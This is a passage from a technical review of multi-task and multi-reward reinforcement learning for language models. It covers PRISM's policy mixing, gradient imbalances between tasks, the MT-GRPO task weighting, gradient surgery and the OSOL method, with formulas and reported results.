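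Their alternative, PRISM, postpones the compromise until the model writes its answer. It trains a separate version of the policy for each reward and one more version that imitates answers with low rewards. All the versions use the same network, but each has its own learned prefix, a short sequence of numbers that the network reads along with the prompt. For every token, the system combines their outputs before choosing what to write:

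z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ − γz₋

zₖ contains the scores that version k gives each possible next token, and z₋ contains those from the version trained on poor answers. The user can change the weights α without retraining. When the researchers raised the weight for correctness, format or length, the corresponding measure improved or increased.

On tool calling, PRISM had a slightly better format score than GDPO (95.2 versus 93.8 percent) and almost the same strict accuracy (36.2 versus 36.4). Its gains on science questions were larger, but one of them appears to be partly due to a calculation error. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paper reports a combined score of 71.3, 8 points above GDPO's. Averaging PRISM's three scores on GPQA, the harder benchmark, the same way as for the other methods reduces the combined score to about 65.9 and the lead to 2.6 points.

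Separate policies still allow some interaction between the rewards, because each reward has its own prefix but the updates for all of them also change the shared network. PRISM standardizes each reward within a group before training that reward's policy, so the size of a reward still doesn't determine its importance. The mixing weights determine importance instead, but they apply to the policies' token scores, so they don't specify how much of one reward the user would give up for another.

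## Unequal gradients despite normalized advantages, 2025–2026

GRPO and its variants rescale rewards or advantages, but the policy gradient multiplies each advantage by ∇ log π, which measures how sensitive an answer's log-probability is to the model's parameters. Rescaling doesn't change this vector, so if it differs between tasks, equal advantages can still produce unequal updates.

### Two prompts with the same advantages

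For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick's formula implies that the length of a prompt's gradient is the standard deviation of its rewards times the distance between the average ∇ log π over right answers and the average over wrong answers. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the same result. Suppose a model gets two prompts, one from each of two tasks, and solves each half the time. In a large group of answers, all the advantages are then ±1 for both prompts, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5. If the distance between the averages is 12 for the first prompt and 2 for the second, the gradients have lengths 6 and 1.

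Zhu and colleagues point out that the advantages in a group add up to zero, so any part of ∇ log π that all the answers share cancels. A task has large gradients when its right and wrong answers would change the parameters in very different ways.

The model's certainty about each token also matters. *PS-PPO* gives an exact formula for the weights of the output layer, where the gradient of one token's log-probability has length

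‖h‖ · ‖e − p‖

In this formula from *PS-PPO* (2026), h is the input to the output layer and p lists the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The vector e has a 1 for the token the model sampled and 0 everywhere else. If that token had a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative had 0.01, ‖e − p‖ is about 0.014. If both had 0.5, ‖e − p‖ is about 0.71, or 50 times as large. The formula shows how two tasks with the same success rate can differ in sensitivity, but it doesn't predict a whole task's gradient, because the gradients of different tokens can partly cancel.

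### Four domains and three kinds of mathematics

In October 2025, Wu, Samanta and colleagues published measurements of gradient imbalances between tasks in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*. They used GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt, to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Every task used the same reward rule: 0 for an answer in the wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 1 for a right answer. The tasks therefore had the same reward range even before normalization.

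One mixture contained four tasks: programming problems (Code), puzzles where the goal is to make a target number from given numbers (Countdown), difficult mathematics problems (MATH), and questions about financial tables and text (FinQA). The other contained three mathematics tasks: Arithmetic, MATH and the harder DeepScaleR. The researchers sampled the tasks in each mixture with equal probability, regardless of dataset size.

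In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient norm was up to 15 times as large for Code as for MATH (about 3.9 times before squaring). For Arithmetic, it was up to 33 times as large as for the other mathematics tasks (about 5.7 times before squaring). The smaller models also had large imbalances.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the model learned more on tasks with larger gradients. At three points in training, they measured the gain in reward as the average over the following steps minus the average over the preceding steps, using windows of 75 steps for the four domains and 25 for mathematics. Code had the largest gradients throughout but one of the smallest gains. Arithmetic had the smallest gains in the second half of training, when the model had little left to learn on it. The trained model answered 99.2 percent of the arithmetic test questions correctly.

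One proposed theoretical explanation is based on curvature. Under standard assumptions, the squared length of a task's gradient divided by the task's remaining room for improvement lies between two constants. A shrinking gradient can therefore indicate progress within one task, but gradient lengths can't be compared directly across tasks because the constants depend on the shape of each task's objective.

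For example, suppose a task's loss is ½βx², where x is the distance from the best parameter value and β is the curvature. The squared gradient is β²x², or 2β times the loss. Two tasks that both have a loss of 0.5 have the same room for improvement, but if β is 1 for one task and 33 for the other, their squared gradients are 1 and 33.

### Practising the tasks with long gradients

In a second test, the researchers sampled tasks with larger gradients more often. They made the probability of sampling task i proportional to exp(‖gᵢ‖/τ), where gᵢ is the task's gradient and a lower temperature τ favours large gradients more strongly. Every task kept a probability of at least about 10 percent. The table shows average test accuracy with τ = 0.01.

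| Model | Mixture | Equal sampling | Sampling by gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Four domains | 52.37% | 50.46% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 63.33% | 64.20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Four domains | 46.62% | 46.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 55.60% | 55.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Four domains | 61.97% | 60.48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 69.67% | 66.00% |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons. The largest fall was in the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics run, where accuracy dropped from 41.4 to 34.2 percent on DeepScaleR and from 68.4 to 64.2 percent on MATH. Arithmetic received the extra practice but gained only 0.4 points, because the model had already almost mastered it.

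Most of the differences are small enough to be noise. When the researchers set τ = 0.1, which made the sampling probabilities nearly equal, Llama's average on the four domains was still 2.9 points below its result with equal sampling, at 43.69 percent. Only the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics result shows a gap larger than that. Wu and colleagues claim only that gradient length is an unreliable guide to how much a task can still improve, not that sampling by it is always worse.

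### Advantages, rewards and answer lengths

Two simpler statistics, average absolute advantage and training reward, didn't explain the imbalance between tasks. Within a task, gradients were usually longer when the average absolute advantage was larger, but this relationship disappeared across tasks. FinQA had much longer gradients than MATH at the same average absolute advantage. Gradients also shrank as the reward rose within each task, but tasks with higher rewards didn't consistently have shorter or longer gradients than the others.

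Prompt length did not explain the differences in gradient size either. FinQA had long prompts (1,162 tokens on average) and large gradients, but Arithmetic had the shortest prompts (105 tokens) and the largest gradients in its mixture. The researchers found no consistent relationship between gradient size and answer length, and they expected none because the loss averages over tokens.

Averaging over tokens, however, removes the effect of answer length only if the tokens' gradients point in roughly the same direction. If the gradients are perpendicular to one another and equal in magnitude, the average over T tokens is smaller than a single token's gradient by a factor of √T, so an answer four times as long has a gradient half as large. Answer length could therefore contribute to the imbalance even though it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

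Wu and colleagues conclude that the imbalance probably comes from inherent differences between the tasks. They infer this by ruling out other explanations, since they did not measure the sensitivity of the log-probabilities separately. Comparing ∇ log π across tasks at matched success rates and answer lengths would test the conclusion more directly.

### Noise and the optimizer

Sampling noise could have created a false imbalance between tasks, because it makes a batch's gradient longer on average. For example, if two tasks' true gradients both have a squared length of 1, but noise adds 4 to one and 99 to the other, the measured values are 5 and 100. Wu and colleagues avoided this bias by taking the dot product of the gradients from two halves of each batch. The noise in the halves is independent, so it averages out and leaves the squared length of the true gradient.

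To save computation, they measured only the last of the 36 attention blocks in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also checked the first and middle blocks, and in all three, Code and FinQA had the longest gradients and MATH the shortest. The imbalance is therefore probably real, but the measurements don't give each task's share of an actual update, which also contains the noise that the dot product removes.

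The optimizer can change those shares further. The paper doesn't name its optimizer, but most language-model training uses a version of Adam, which corrects an imbalance only where tasks affect different parameters. Zhu and colleagues found that only about 20 percent of parameters changed by more than 0.00001 in their reinforcement learning runs, so tasks may partly use separate parameters. One could measure how much imbalance remains by applying each task's part of an actual Adam step separately and recording how much the model's answers change.

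### More imbalance and less imbalance

Wu and colleagues' sampling experiment gave the tasks with the largest gradients even more influence. Accuracy was lower, but that doesn't show that giving those tasks less influence would raise accuracy, because equal sampling could already be close to the best choice. Changing how often tasks are sampled also changes how much experience the model gets from each one, while rescaling gradients does not.

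Rescaling the gradients to the same length wouldn't make the tasks improve equally fast. With plain gradient descent and perpendicular gradients, a small step improves task i's objective by about α‖gᵢ‖², where α is the learning rate. In the extreme case, Arithmetic would improve 33 times as fast as another task. With rescaled gradients, the improvement would be proportional to ‖gᵢ‖, and Arithmetic would still improve 5.7 times as fast.

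A direct test would keep equal sampling, rescale each task's gradient to the same length, and retune the learning rate both with and without rescaling. Wu and colleagues recommend gradient-level corrections but leave them to future work.

### Equal advantages and weighted tasks

Researchers in 2026 mostly tested corrections to advantages, sampling or gradient directions. Lv and colleagues divided advantages by a separate scale for each of their nine long-document tasks, which made the average absolute advantage vary less between tasks. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.18 with their method, 0.34 with GRPO and 0.54 without division.

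This makes the advantages more equal, but it equalizes the gradients only if ∇ log π is similar across tasks, which the FinQA and MATH measurements make doubtful. The full method, which also adjusts for each prompt's difficulty, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on long-document benchmarks from 62.2 to 63.0, but an average can't show whether the weakest training tasks improved.

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, aimed at the weakest tasks directly. Their method, MT-GRPO, gives each task a weight that determines its share of the training batch. It raises the weights of tasks with a low value of

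Iₖ + λJₖ

Here Jₖ is task k's average reward, Iₖ is its recent improvement on the GRPO objective, and λ controls how much the method favours tasks with low rewards. When the weights were based on rewards alone, they collapsed onto whichever task was currently worst, and the model was barely trained on the others.

The method also corrects for groups that contribute no gradient because every answer gets the same reward. Suppose two tasks have equal weights and each supplies 50 prompts, but 60 percent of the first task's prompts and 20 percent of the second's produce such groups. The batch then has 20 useful prompts from the first task and 40 from the second. MT-GRPO draws extra prompts from tasks with many zero-gradient groups until the useful prompts match the intended shares or it reaches a limit on resampling.

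Ramesh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on easy, medium and hard versions of Countdown, logic puzzles (Zebra) and pattern puzzles (ARC). With λ = 1.2, accuracy on the worst of the nine tasks was 16 points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, the variant that replaces groups whose rewards are all identical. Raising λ improved the worst task but reduced average accuracy. With λ at 0.1 or 0.3, the model did better than with DAPO on hard tasks and worse on easy ones.

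In a smaller experiment with only the three medium tasks, MT-GRPO improved both worst-task and average accuracy because it shifted training away from Countdown, where the other methods were gaining little. On a mixture of mathematics, science questions and ARC, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with MT-GRPO reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25 percent in 5.5 hours, compared with 13.3 hours for DAPO.

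These results show that extra training can help neglected tasks, but not that unequal gradient lengths caused the neglect, because MT-GRPO neither measures nor equalizes those lengths.

Weighting tasks by their rewards can also bring back the problem of rewards being on different scales. Suppose a summarization task scores word overlap and excellent summaries get only 0.4, while a multiple-choice task can reach 1. A sampler that favours low rewards would keep selecting summarization after the model had stopped improving at it. MT-GRPO's improvement term wouldn't prevent this, because it gives more weight to tasks that have stalled. Measuring each task's distance from its own target, as Corrado and colleagues do for robots, avoids the problem if the targets are realistic.

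Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, use a similar sampler with a bonus for data sources it hasn't sampled recently. For GRPO, it favours sources with low recent rewards. In their GRPO experiments, the lowest-reward source changed about 20 times per 1,000 steps on average, so fixed extra weights could soon be out of date. They report better results on the worst source, with almost no extra computation. Their theoretical guarantee assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

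### Gradient directions and a rotating lead

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies a version of PCGrad's projection separately within each module of the network, so that a conflict in one module doesn't affect the others. In training on mathematics, chat and instruction following, this method gave stronger and more balanced results than simple mixing or a projection applied to the whole gradient. Like PCGrad, it removes conflicts between gradients but doesn't make them equally long. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses gradient directions to choose what to train on, favouring domains whose recent gradients align with those of other domains.

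However, gradient alignment may be a poor guide to interference. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, ran 16 controlled tests of how an update for one domain affected another. The gradients were aligned in nine tests, but some of these updates still did substantial damage. The damage correlated more closely with how far an update reversed the previous update's changes to token probabilities (correlation 0.40, 95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.69).

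OSOL deliberately makes the weights unequal. At each step, it gives one domain a larger weight than the others. If the previous step lowered the probabilities of some of that domain's tokens, OSOL discourages the model from immediately raising them. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its average score across domains was 0.482, 5.7 percent higher than with modular gradient surgery.

Giving every domain the same weight in OSOL cut the average score by 51.4 percent, to about 0.23. Equal weights alone probably don't explain the drop, because modular gradient surgery scored about 0.46 without prioritizing one domain. The penalty on reversals may have made training unstable when no domain had a larger weight. Lin and colleagues also found that replacing the penalty's ranked token weights with random ones cut the average by 50.8 percent, so OSOL seems to depend heavily on its exact settings.
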